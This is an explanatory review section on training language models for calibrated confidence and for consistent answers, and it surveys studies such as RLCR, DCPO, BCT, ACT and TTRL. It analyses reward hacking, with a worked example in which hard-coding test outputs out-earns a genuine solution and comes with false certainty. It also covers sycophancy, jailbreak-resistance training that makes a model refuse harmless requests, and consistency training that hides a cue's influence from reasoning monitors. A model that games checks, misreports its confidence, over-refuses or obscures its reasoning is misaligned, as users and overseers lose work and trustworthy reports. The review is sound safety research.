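RLCR has the lower ECE in every row. Its accuracy is higher in four rows and lower in three, with differences between −1.6 and +3.8 points. The RLCR reward seems to improve calibration reliably but have no consistent effect on accuracy. In the last two rows, RLVR left the models less accurate on new tasks than they were before training, and RLCR lowered their accuracy less.

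RL-ARC, which adds a second confidence score for the reasoning, reduced the ECE in the last three rows further, to between 0.16 and 0.19. It was also 0.6 to 1.3 points more accurate than RLCR. Its AUROC on these tasks was the same as RLCR's for Qwen2.5-7B and the Llama model, and slightly higher for Qwen3-8B (0.69 against 0.66). Most of the further improvement in calibration therefore seems to come from lower confidence overall, which fits the reward's bias towards understatement.

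### Why the calibration transfers

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR's calibration carries over to new tasks. Writing about uncertainty may help the model notice problems. The model has to keep adjusting its confidence as its answers improve during training, which may make its calibration more robust. And a single network that solves the problem and judges the solution can use the same internal representations for both.

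They tested the first idea by removing the written analysis. RLCR's ECE on new tasks rose from 0.21 to 0.26, and the average output shrank from 300 tokens to 179. Asking the RLVR model for the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39. The written analysis therefore improves calibration, but the reward improves it much more.

In a further experiment, the researchers took a finished RLVR model and applied the calibration reward only to its analysis and confidence. The ECE was 0.08 on HotpotQA and 0.25 on new tasks, so much of the improvement in calibration is possible without changing the answers. However, the AUROC on new tasks was 0.57, compared with 0.68 for RLCR. RLCR may have done better because the model learns to answer and to judge its answers at the same time, or the finished RLVR model may just have been a poor starting point.

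An alternative to RLCR is a separate *confidence classifier*, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are correct. On HotpotQA, classifiers came close to RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07 or 0.09 depending on how they were trained. On new tasks, their ECE was 0.24 or 0.33, and a much simpler predictor that used the RLVR model's internal state had an ECE of 0.38. Access to that internal state therefore isn't enough by itself for good calibration on new tasks.

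After training on BigMath, the classifiers were better than RLCR at distinguishing correct from incorrect mathematics answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 and the same ECE of 0.10. Someone who needs confidence scores for one familiar kind of problem, and can run a second model, may not need to change the reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar problems, however, RLCR still had a slightly lower ECE than either classifier.

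### Choosing between sampled answers

Better-calibrated confidence can improve a model's final answers without changing how it solves problems. Suppose a model answers a question five times, giving one answer three times with 30% confidence each and another twice with 60% confidence each. A majority vote picks the first answer. Weighting each vote by its confidence gives totals of 0.9 and 1.2, so the second answer wins.

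Damani and colleagues tested confidence-weighted voting, which weights each sampled answer by the model's stated confidence, with the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model on all seven datasets. On average, it was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote, choosing the single most confident answer, or weighting votes by the probability the model gave to its own text. It needs no extra training or labels, but it needs several samples per question.

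The samples can also be used to check whether the confidences are consistent with each other. If only one answer can be right, the confidences in different answers should add up to no more than 100%, whereas three incompatible answers at 90% each add up to 270%. RLCR's totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA and exceeded it on less familiar questions, though by less than RLVR's did. When the researchers kept an answer fixed and sampled several analyses of it, the stated confidence usually varied little. Calibration training thus produced some consistency that wasn't directly rewarded, since the reward scored each answer separately.

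### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

After training on BigMath, RLCR's written analyses were generic, so Damani and colleagues tried a supervised warm-up on 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This improved calibration, but accuracy on new tasks fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the warm-up. The drop was largely a formatting problem. The researchers found that the model often worked out the right answer and then put an arbitrary number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

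In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove that improving an overconfident model's accuracy works against improving its calibration if the model is more confident when it is right, as models tend to be. An update that makes right answers more common then also raises the model's average confidence, which needs to fall to correct the overconfidence.

The proof holds the model's accuracy fixed when it calculates the direction for calibration, and this matters. Let $p$ be the accuracy, and let $c_1$ and $c_0$ be the average confidence in right and wrong answers. Average confidence is $c=p\,c_1+(1-p)\,c_0$. If $p$ rises while $c_1$ and $c_0$ stay the same, the amount of overconfidence changes at the rate

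$$\frac{d(c-p)}{dp}=(c_1-c_0)-1\le 0.$$

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and reports 95% confidence in right answers and 85% in wrong ones. Its average confidence is 91%, which is 31 points too high. If accuracy rises to 70%, average confidence rises to 92%, but the excess falls to 22 points. Higher accuracy reduces overconfidence here, so the theorem doesn't establish that accuracy and calibration conflict in general. The theorem also concerns single training steps and is compatible with the result that RLCR gives the highest reward when a model gives its best answer and reports its confidence honestly.

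The experiments are better evidence of a practical problem. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and averaged the results over five benchmarks. Accuracy was 60.4% with ordinary GRPO and 56.5% with RLCR. But asking the GRPO model to state its confidence reduced its accuracy to 57.4%, so most of the 3.9-point gap may come from the request and not from the calibration reward. Compared with the GRPO model when asked for its confidence, RLCR scored 2 to 3 points higher on three easier benchmarks and 7.2 and 4.2 points lower on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Each AIME has only 30 questions, so these losses are uncertain, but they would fit RLCR's weak reward for progress on hard problems. Accuracy also fell from 32.0% to 26.7% on LiveCodeBench v5, a programming benchmark.

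*Decoupled calibration policy optimisation* (DCPO) gives separate rewards to separate parts of the output. The reasoning and answer earn reward for being correct, and the confidence earns reward for being close to a target. The target is a weighted average of the success rate across the group of sampled answers and the result for the particular answer, which counts as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 6 of 8 answers are right and the weights are equal, the target is 87.5% for a right answer and 37.5% for a wrong one.

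DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR. When Ma and colleagues kept the same targets but trained everything jointly, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.258. This is good evidence that separation helps in their setting, whatever the reason. The separation is incomplete because both parts of the output come from the same weights.

DCPO gives up the guarantee of a proper score because it penalises the absolute distance from the target. If a model couldn't tell its six right answers from its two wrong ones, it would score best by reporting 87.5% confidence in all eight, although only 75% are correct. The low ECE suggests this did little harm in practice.

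### Confidence in the probability of an answer

Models also express confidence through the probabilities they assign to their answers. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, an Amazon study by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, measures confidence by the probability of the token that states the final choice, such as "B" or "Unsafe". The team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 500 examples each of common-sense questions and content moderation.

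Supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration than RLVR but lower accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the 8-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.06 and an accuracy of 81.3% after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 0.15 and 83.8% after RLVR. The pattern was similar on related questions not used in training, although the gap in ECE nearly disappeared for the largest model.

The supervised models answered immediately while the RLVR models reasoned first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Yaldiz and colleagues show why this difference matters. They sampled 64 outputs per question from the models before training, and the final token had a probability above 0.99 in about 95% to almost 100% of them. RLVR could hardly reinforce a lower-probability final token when the models almost never produced one.

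They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different choice. The model switched its choice in 92% to 100% of cases and was still almost certain. When it writes the final token, it is copying a conclusion from the text above, and the probability measures how clearly that text points to an answer. Damani and colleagues saw the same problem with answer probabilities from their RLVR model, which had an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA.

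Yaldiz and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by training the final token separately. They pushed that token's probability towards 1 when the answer was correct, and pushed the probabilities of all the options towards equality when it was wrong. On CommonsenseQA, this lowered the largest model's ECE to 0.11 and its accuracy to 82.4%. On the related questions, this model was better calibrated and more accurate than the RLVR model. They picked the best checkpoint of every model using the test set, so these figures are probably somewhat optimistic. They also tried a KL penalty on the smallest model, but it barely changed the model's calibration.

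### Training for several answers

One answer with one confidence is not enough for some questions, such as which illness a patient has when the symptoms fit several. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give a set of different answers in a single output, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score. If a question has only one right answer, the method requires the confidences to add up to at most 100%, a requirement that RLCR sometimes failed to meet on unfamiliar questions.

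Puri and colleagues compared these sets with repeated samples from a model trained by RLCR to give one answer at a time. On a medical dataset, a set of three diagnoses contained 0.77 correct ones on average and took 510 tokens, while three separate samples contained 0.65 and took 1,378. But the first diagnosis in the set was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On programming problems, the accuracy of the first answer rose instead, from 27% to 48%.

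The solutions did change, but the calibration term doesn't seem to be responsible. Models trained to give several answers without any reward for confidence did about as well, with 0.79 correct diagnoses per set and 49% accuracy for the first program. The change came from rewarding several answers, and scoring confidence mainly affected the confidence the models stated.

### Guessing in leading models

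Some of the strongest current models still often guess when they don't know a fact. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the factual questions it can't answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November, reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In October, Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort had the best score on the same test, which also counts accuracy, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that fewer hallucinations also helped raise another Google model's overall benchmark score.

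A model can know more and still guess, as GPT-6.2 Astra did despite having the second-highest accuracy on the same test. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and gives false answers to 59% of the rest, it answers about 24% of all questions falsely. The 59% rate measures how readily a model abstains, so a model that always guessed would score badly even if it honestly reported 10% confidence. We also can't link these results to calibration rewards without knowing how each company trained its models.

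### Sycophancy and reward hacking

Neither Damani and colleagues nor Yaldiz and colleagues tested whether calibration training reduces sycophancy or reward hacking. The RLCR formula suggests it could reduce sycophancy if the training prompts elicit it. Suppose the prompts include students' suggested answers, which are right half the time, and the model is right 95% of the time when it calculates the answer itself. Under RLVR, the average reward is 0.45 higher for calculating than for copying the suggestion. Under RLCR with honest confidence, the average reward is 0.90 for calculating and 0.25 for copying, a difference of 0.65.

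By the same arithmetic, RLCR can increase the incentive to exploit a flawed checker. Suppose a genuine solution has a 90% chance of passing the visible tests, and a program that just returns the expected values is certain to pass. On average, the hack then receives 0.10 more reward than the genuine solution under RLVR and 0.19 more under RLCR. Because the calibration reward compares confidence with the checker's result, the model would also learn to report 100% confidence in a program that doesn't work.

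## Training for consistent answers to related prompts

Developers can train against sycophancy directly by teaching the model to answer a question the same way whether or not the prompt includes a misleading suggestion. The target is the model's own answer to the question without the suggestion, so this training doesn't need the correct answers that calibration training requires. The two main methods of this kind are supervised and fit the model to a fixed target instead of rewarding what it samples. Developers therefore apply them before or after a stage of reinforcement learning, not as part of it.

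### Bias-augmented consistency training

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the older of the two methods, known as BCT. A pair of prompts from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* shows how it works. One prompt asks for the greatest common divisor (GCD) of 56 and 21, which is 7. In the other, the user thinks the GCD is 14, because dividing 56 by 21 leaves a remainder of 14, and asks whether that is right. BCT has three steps:

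1. Give the model the *clean* prompt, which contains no misleading cue, and sample an answer with its reasoning.
2. Add the cue to make the *wrapped* prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the answer from step 1 in response to the wrapped prompt.

If the model works through the divisions and reaches 7, it learns to do the same for the user who suggested 14. If it makes a mistake and reaches 9, it learns to tell that user 9.

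In terms of the general consistency function, BCT enforces an invariance by relabelling. Let $\pi_0$ be the model before training, $x_c$ the clean prompt and $x_w$ the wrapped one. The average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot|x_c)}\left[-\log\pi(y|x_w)\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot|x_c)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x_w)\big)+H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the original answers to the clean prompt, which training cannot change. The loss is therefore lowest when the model answers the wrapped prompt exactly as the original model answered the clean one. If the original model got 10% of clean prompts and 60% of wrapped prompts wrong, perfect training would bring the second figure down to 10% and no lower.

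Chua and colleagues tested BCT on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 10,000 training examples built from multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested an answer. They chose the suggested option at random, so it was sometimes correct. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user proposed. They also added 10,000 ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own replies, to keep the model from forgetting how to follow instructions.

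On new sets of questions, the original model chose a particular wrong option 23 percentage points more often when the prompt pushed it toward that option. BCT reduced this difference to 3 points. In a control model, which continued training on clean prompts with its own answers, the difference fell only to 16 points. Accuracy on clean prompts was 62.9% originally, 61.5% after BCT and 61.1% for the control.

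Some of the resistance carried over to eight kinds of cue that were absent from the training data. The average effect of these cues fell from 43 points to 27, compared with 38 for the control. The model changed a correct answer 17% of the time when the user asked "Are you sure?", down from 50%, but a plausible argument for a wrong answer still had an effect of 59 points, down from 67. When the model judged which of two texts was better, swapping their order changed its verdict about as often as before. Chua and colleagues suggest that the effect of order is harder to reduce because the prompt contains no text for the model to learn to ignore.

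More varied training prompts also reduced the effect of the other cues further, by 37% with 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion and by 20% with a single wording. However, the model's answers to ten paraphrases of the same question varied slightly more after BCT than before, and they varied just as much in the control. Pres and colleagues conjectured that training on a range of consistency requirements might make a model more consistent in general, but training on this one requirement did not.

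### Activation consistency training

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced a second method, activation consistency training (ACT), which works on the model's internal state. As a language model reads a prompt, each layer of the network updates a list of numbers for every token. ACT trains the model so that these numbers, its *activations*, are the same for the wrapped prompt as for the clean one. The loss is

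$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\left[\,\big\|h_{\theta,t,\ell}(x_w)-h_{\theta_0,t,\ell}(x_c)\big\|^2\,\right],$$

where $h$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $\ell$, $\theta$ stands for the current weights and $\theta_0$ for the original ones. The activations for the clean prompt stay fixed, so only the processing of the wrapped prompt changes. ACT never uses a written answer.

Matching every token made training unstable, so Irpan and colleagues compared only the ending that both prompts share. If the user's opinion comes before the question, that ending can include the whole question. The GCD prompts end in different words, so the comparison would cover little more than the formatting at the end of the user's turn.

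The idea for ACT came from an experiment that involved no training. Irpan and colleagues recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on a clean prompt and copied them into the model while it read the wrapped prompt. This raised the rate at which the model resisted the wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%, or to 65% when they copied activations at only one layer. ACT trains the model to produce activations close to the copied ones on its own.

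BCT and ACT change a model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance between the two sets of activations, while ACT barely reduced the BCT loss. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared the average shift in the same model's activations after each kind of training. The two shifts were unrelated in some parts of the network and pointed in opposite directions in deeper layers.

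### Sycophancy in ordinary models

Irpan and colleagues compared both methods on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger commercial model, with its extended reasoning switched off. One baseline was fine-tuning on clean-prompt answers that Chua and colleagues had generated with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Another was *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The preferred answer was the model's response to the clean prompt, and the other was its response to the wrapped prompt.

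The table shows how often each model resisted a wrong suggestion on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. The figures in brackets are each model's accuracy on MMLU without suggestions.

| Model | Before | GPT-3.5 answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% (61.0%) | 61.8% (52.8%) | 72.0% (60.9%) | 64.0% (58.6%) | 61.7% (61.6%) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% (76.9%) | 70.3% (77.3%) | 71.9% (77.2%) | 82.4% (77.7%) | 80.0% (78.7%) |
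| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% (65.9%) | 64.0% (65.3%) | 66.1% (65.3%) | 73.3% (66.5%) | 74.0% (66.0%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% (81.4%) | 73.0% (79.7%) | 72.5% (82.9%) | 80.1% (83.3%) | 79.5% (82.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% (90.3%) | 81.4% (66.4%) | 73.0% (89.6%) | 86.7% (87.8%) | 89.2% (89.1%) |

ACT and BCT raised resistance to sycophancy by 10 to 15 points in the Gemma models, mostly without loss of accuracy. Gemini gained much less, 0.7 points with ACT and 3.2 with BCT, perhaps because it was already fairly resistant. DPO made Gemini considerably more sycophantic. Training Gemini on the old GPT-3.5 answers lowered its accuracy by 24 points, which is a good reason to use a model's own current answers as targets.

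### Jailbreaks and harmless requests

A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to make a model carry out a request that it would normally refuse, for example by asking it to play a character who never says no. The clean prompt is the bare request, and the jailbreak is the wrapper. Irpan and colleagues kept only cases in which the model refused the clean prompt but complied with the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. A model can resist jailbreaks by refusing everything, so they also measured how often it answered harmless requests that look dangerous. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

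| Training | Successful jailbreaks, ClearHarm | Successful jailbreaks, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

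BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. ACT stopped far fewer attacks but caused fewer of these refusals. The pattern was the same for Gemma 3 27B, where BCT cut successful ClearHarm attacks from 76.4% to 11.0% and ACT cut them to 56.3%. Combining the two methods on Gemini gave about the same result as BCT alone.

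The harmless sets are small, with 86 and 105 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, but the fall from 98.1% to 73.1% is too large to dismiss. Irpan and colleagues expect this drop would shrink if developers added examples of harmless requests to the training data, as they usually do, but they did not test this. Fresh answers also had no clear advantage here, because answers from the previous Gemini model gave less protection than BCT but caused fewer needless refusals.

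The protection may also depend on details of the training. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to train Gemma 3 27B on jailbreaks, and attacks from ClearHarm succeeded 49% of the time before training and 51% after. The same training cut a measure of sycophancy by 58%, although it included no sycophancy prompts.

Transfer can also do harm. Gemma models tend to write increasingly distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting their answers. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to train Gemma 3 27B to stay calm. Its average frustration score fell from 4.5 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. They think the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is appropriate when a user is dissatisfied but not when someone asks for help with a weapon.

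### Ignoring too much, and hiding the influence

A model that learns to ignore suggestions may also ignore ones it should follow. After BCT, Chua and colleagues' model was less accurate on tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistakes exactly (45.0%, down from 52.4%). The title of *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) states the general problem. The clean answer contains no information about whether the model should have followed a cue, so BCT has no way to teach it to distinguish a user's correct, relevant claims from false ones.

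BCT can also hide a cue's influence without removing it. The target response was written without the cue, so it never mentions the cue, and training penalises any reasoning that does. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. On questions where adding the cue had switched the answer to the wrong option it favoured, both models mentioned the cue much less often after BCT. Someone monitoring the reasoning for sycophancy would have less evidence to work with.

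Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and leaves the reasoning out of the reward. The model answers the clean and the wrapped prompt 128 times each. Let $p_c$ and $p_w$ be the shares of answers that match the suggestion on each prompt, and let $T$ be 1 if a particular answer matches it and 0 if not. Each answer to the wrapped prompt earns

$$r=-(p_w-p_c)(T-p_w).$$

If the model picks the suggested option 40% of the time on the wrapped prompt and 5% on the clean one, an answer that follows the suggestion gets a reward of −0.21 and any other answer gets +0.14. This pushes the rate on the wrapped prompt down towards 5%, whichever option is correct. The rewards shrink in size as the gap between the two rates closes, although GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation would largely cancel this.

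Imran and colleagues trained on one kind of cue, a plausible argument for a wrong answer, and tested on five other kinds, using much harder questions. For Llama, their method and BCT reduced the effect of the other cues about equally. For GPT-OSS-20B, only their method reduced it on average, because BCT made the model much worse at revising a wrong answer already placed in its side of the conversation. Their method didn't significantly reduce mentions of any of the five other cues, but GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the trained cue less often. The method needed only 64 questions, compared with at least 2,000 for BCT, but it sampled over 16,000 answers to them.

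*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes another variant, closer to BCT, in which a teacher model receives the clean question and a student model receives the misleading one. "On-policy" means that the student trains on answers it samples itself, so it can learn to recover from its own mistakes, whereas BCT trains it only on finished answers.

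### Models that already have the fault

Irpan and colleagues warn that ACT and BCT assume a model behaves well on clean prompts, and could make it consistently unsafe if it doesn't. To study models with built-in faults, Africa and Mani trained five open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters to show each of four faults, using five random seeds for each model and fault. They also trained two 70-billion-parameter models once per fault, for a total of 108 model organisms.

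The sycophancy model organisms were trained on greatest common divisor (GCD) problems in which the user was always right, then tested on whether they confirmed wrong answers. The reward hacking organisms learned tricks such as hard-coding the results of visible tests. A third group was trained on subtly risky financial advice and showed *emergent misalignment*, which is harmful behaviour across many topics after training on a narrow one. The last group relied on a *spurious correlation* between mentions of ambiance and high ratings in restaurant reviews.

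Africa and Mani then applied seven consistency methods. Two were ACT and BCT. In the other five, the organism answers new prompts, a procedure selects or revises the answers, and the organism trains on the result. The control was plain self-training, in which the organism trains on its own answers without any selection or revision. The table gives the average change in the rate of each fault, in percentage points, for the smaller models.

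| Method | Training target | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Activations on the clean prompt | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| BCT | Output on the clean prompt | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Self-confidence | Most probable of three answers | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | Best of three answers from different sampling rules, ranked by another model | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
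| Multi-view consistency | Answer that agrees with one given in another format | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | Revised draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | Answer with the model's own score attached | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| Plain self-training (control) | Answer built from the most likely token at each step | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Africa and Mani count 602 runs, although the run counts in their results tables add up to 682. Across all seven methods, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%. Sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs, and spurious correlations in half of them. Results varied so much between runs that the standard deviation often exceeded the average change.

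ACT and BCT had the largest effects. Reward hacking started at about 76% on average, and ACT reduced it in all 20 runs and BCT in 19. Sycophancy started at about 78%, and ACT reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs and BCT in 7, though the BCT result could be due to chance.

These large effects call for caution because the organisms scored close to chance on MMLU after ACT and BCT, averaging 28% and 26% where random guessing would give 25%. After the other five methods, they averaged about 52%. The paper's tables of these scores don't fully agree, but if the low figures are right, some organisms may have stopped hacking because they had lost most of their general ability. Irpan and colleagues saw no such drop. One possible cause is the BCT loss function described in the appendix of *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, which differs from the one in the main text. It compares next-token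 predictions at overlapping positions in the two sequences, which could damage the model when the prompts are worded differently.

### When choosing the best answer makes things worse

Several of these methods sample multiple answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Africa and Mani prove how this affects how common misalignment is. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ is misaligned. If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, keeping the best of $k$ answers makes misalignment at least as common as in a single draw, and a larger $k$ never reduces it. If $\eta$ never rises as the score rises, the opposite holds.

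Suppose that half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones are misaligned. A single draw is misaligned 50% of the time. The best of four scores low only if all four do, which has a probability of 1/16, so it is misaligned with probability

$$\tfrac{15}{16}\times 0.6+\tfrac{1}{16}\times 0.4=0.5875.$$

With the two rates swapped, the best of four would be misaligned 41.25% of the time.

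The proof generalises this arithmetic. If a single score is at most $t$ with probability $F(t)$, then all $k$ independent scores are at most $t$ with probability $F(t)^k$, which is no larger than $F(t)$. Selection therefore shifts the scores upwards, and the rate of misalignment after selection is the average of $\eta$ over the shifted scores. This average always lies between the lowest and highest values of $\eta$. In the example, the highest-scoring of a million answers would be misaligned at most 60% of the time.

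This limit shows why selection can't explain most of what happened. When Africa and Mani grouped answers by score, the rate of misalignment usually varied by less than 10 points between groups. In the larger instruction-tuned Llama model, for example, the rate for reward hacking ranged from 47% to 56%. Choosing among such answers could account for only a small part of a 28-point change. The rule also assumes that answers are drawn independently from one distribution, and diverse decoding doesn't draw them that way.

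They also varied the number of candidates for three of the methods, on reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B. Using a single answer, with nothing to select from, reduced hacking about as much as using several or more. For self-rewarding, the reduction was 22.0% with one candidate and 7.3% with 16. For self-confidence, it was 17.1% with one, 19.5% with four and 9.8% with 16. (The paper doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points or relative changes.)

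### What plain self-training explains

Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in the training data. Answers to new prompts differ in topic and style from the data that taught the organism its fault, so training on them can weaken the fault whichever answers the method picks. The control, plain self-training, supports this for reward hacking. It reduced hacking by 7.1 points, more than self-confidence, multi-view consistency or self-rewarding did. However, the shift can't explain all of the reduction, since diverse decoding reduced hacking by 29 points more than the control in matched runs.

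The control barely changed sycophancy, while four of the five methods that select or revise answers increased it by 4 to 8 points. Africa and Mani take this as evidence that selection and revision cause the increase. The evidence is thin, because only multi-view consistency differed significantly from the control in matched runs, and most of the methods also sampled more randomly than the control did. Their own measurements also fit the explanation poorly. The scores were barely related to sycophancy, so choosing the highest-scoring answer should have made little difference. When they used a separate reward model to choose among the answers, sycophancy fell in just 2 of 20 runs, but the average increase was only 1.5 points.

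They also suggest that the faults respond differently because sycophantic answers follow a rigid template of praise and agreement, while reward hacks vary a great deal. Pressure for consistency might therefore strengthen sycophancy and weaken reward hacking. As a test, they compared the training answers that a small and a large Llama model produced for the same prompts. The answers diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This is only indirect support, because it measures differences between two models and not how stable a fault is within one.

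### What the model does on the clean prompt

Irpan and colleagues found that ACT and BCT reduce sycophancy, while Africa and Mani found that they tend to increase it. Both results make sense if consistency training teaches a model to answer wrapped prompts as it already answers clean ones. If BCT worked perfectly, the model would show a fault as often on wrapped prompts as it did on clean ones. An ordinary model that is wrong on 5% of clean prompts and 40% of wrapped ones would improve to 5% on wrapped prompts. The rate would instead rise to 90% for a model organism that shows its fault on 90% of clean prompts and 78% of wrapped ones. Africa and Mani give this explanation, noting that their organisms were already sycophantic and often showed the fault on clean prompts.

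The GCD example fits this explanation imperfectly, because its clean prompt contains no suggestion to agree with. Counting the sycophantic answers to clean prompts would test the explanation directly. Another possible explanation is that the model can no longer calculate a GCD, and so can't correct a user who gets it wrong.

Better support comes from faulty models that mostly behaved well on clean prompts. Gautam and colleagues trained models with *inoculation prompting*, a method from Wichers and colleagues in which a system prompt explicitly asks for the bad behaviour during training. The models then mostly behaved well without that prompt and badly when it returned. Gautam and colleagues next applied BCT, using the models' good answers as targets for prompts that included the bad instruction. Misalignment dropped to near zero in all three models they tested. The faults in these models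 were also artificial, so an artificial fault alone doesn't make BCT backfire.

Ordinary instruction tuning may provide the good behaviour that consistency training needs. The five methods that select or revise answers raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. This comparison did not include ACT or BCT. Africa and Mani recommend dealing with faults like sycophancy before consistency training and testing for them again afterwards.

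It is unclear how closely the organisms resemble models whose faults arise naturally. The sycophancy organisms learned their fault from only about 20 examples, repeated ten times or more, which may have made the fault unusually uniform. None of the organisms was deceptive. Results also differed with model size. In the 70-billion-parameter organisms, the five methods that select or revise answers increased reward hacking by an average of 23 points and did not reduce it in any of ten runs, the reverse of the result in smaller models. Each of those runs used a single random seed, and Africa and Mani treat the reversal as exploratory.

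## Agreement among a model's own answers as the reward

Another way to train for consistency is to ask a model the same question many times and reward the answer it gives most often. This needs no answer key and no second version of the question. Most tests use mathematics and open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy usually rises quickly at first but often collapses if training continues, and some models end up giving the same answer to every question.

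### Voting on a pseudo-label

The method replaces the answer key in RLVR with a vote. For each question, the trainer takes four steps:

1. Sample a group of answers from the current model.
2. Take the most common final answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 to the others.
4. Update the model as in ordinary RLVR.

Suppose a model answers 18 − 12 sixteen times and gives 6 in nine answers, 5 in five and 4 in two. Each answer of 6 earns the reward because 6 is the most common answer. If 5 had been the most common, each answer of 5 would have earned the reward, even though 5 is wrong. The method relies on common answers being right more often than rare ones, which is usually true of mathematics problems that a model can partly solve.

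Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, called their version test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the questions it is tested on, without seeing the correct answers. They sampled 64 answers per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. The table shows single-answer accuracy before and after training. The AMC is an easier competition than the AIME, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

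| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B probably learned, among other things, to stop once it had an answer, so some of this gain may not reflect better mathematics. Before training, it solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems in an average of 624 tokens.

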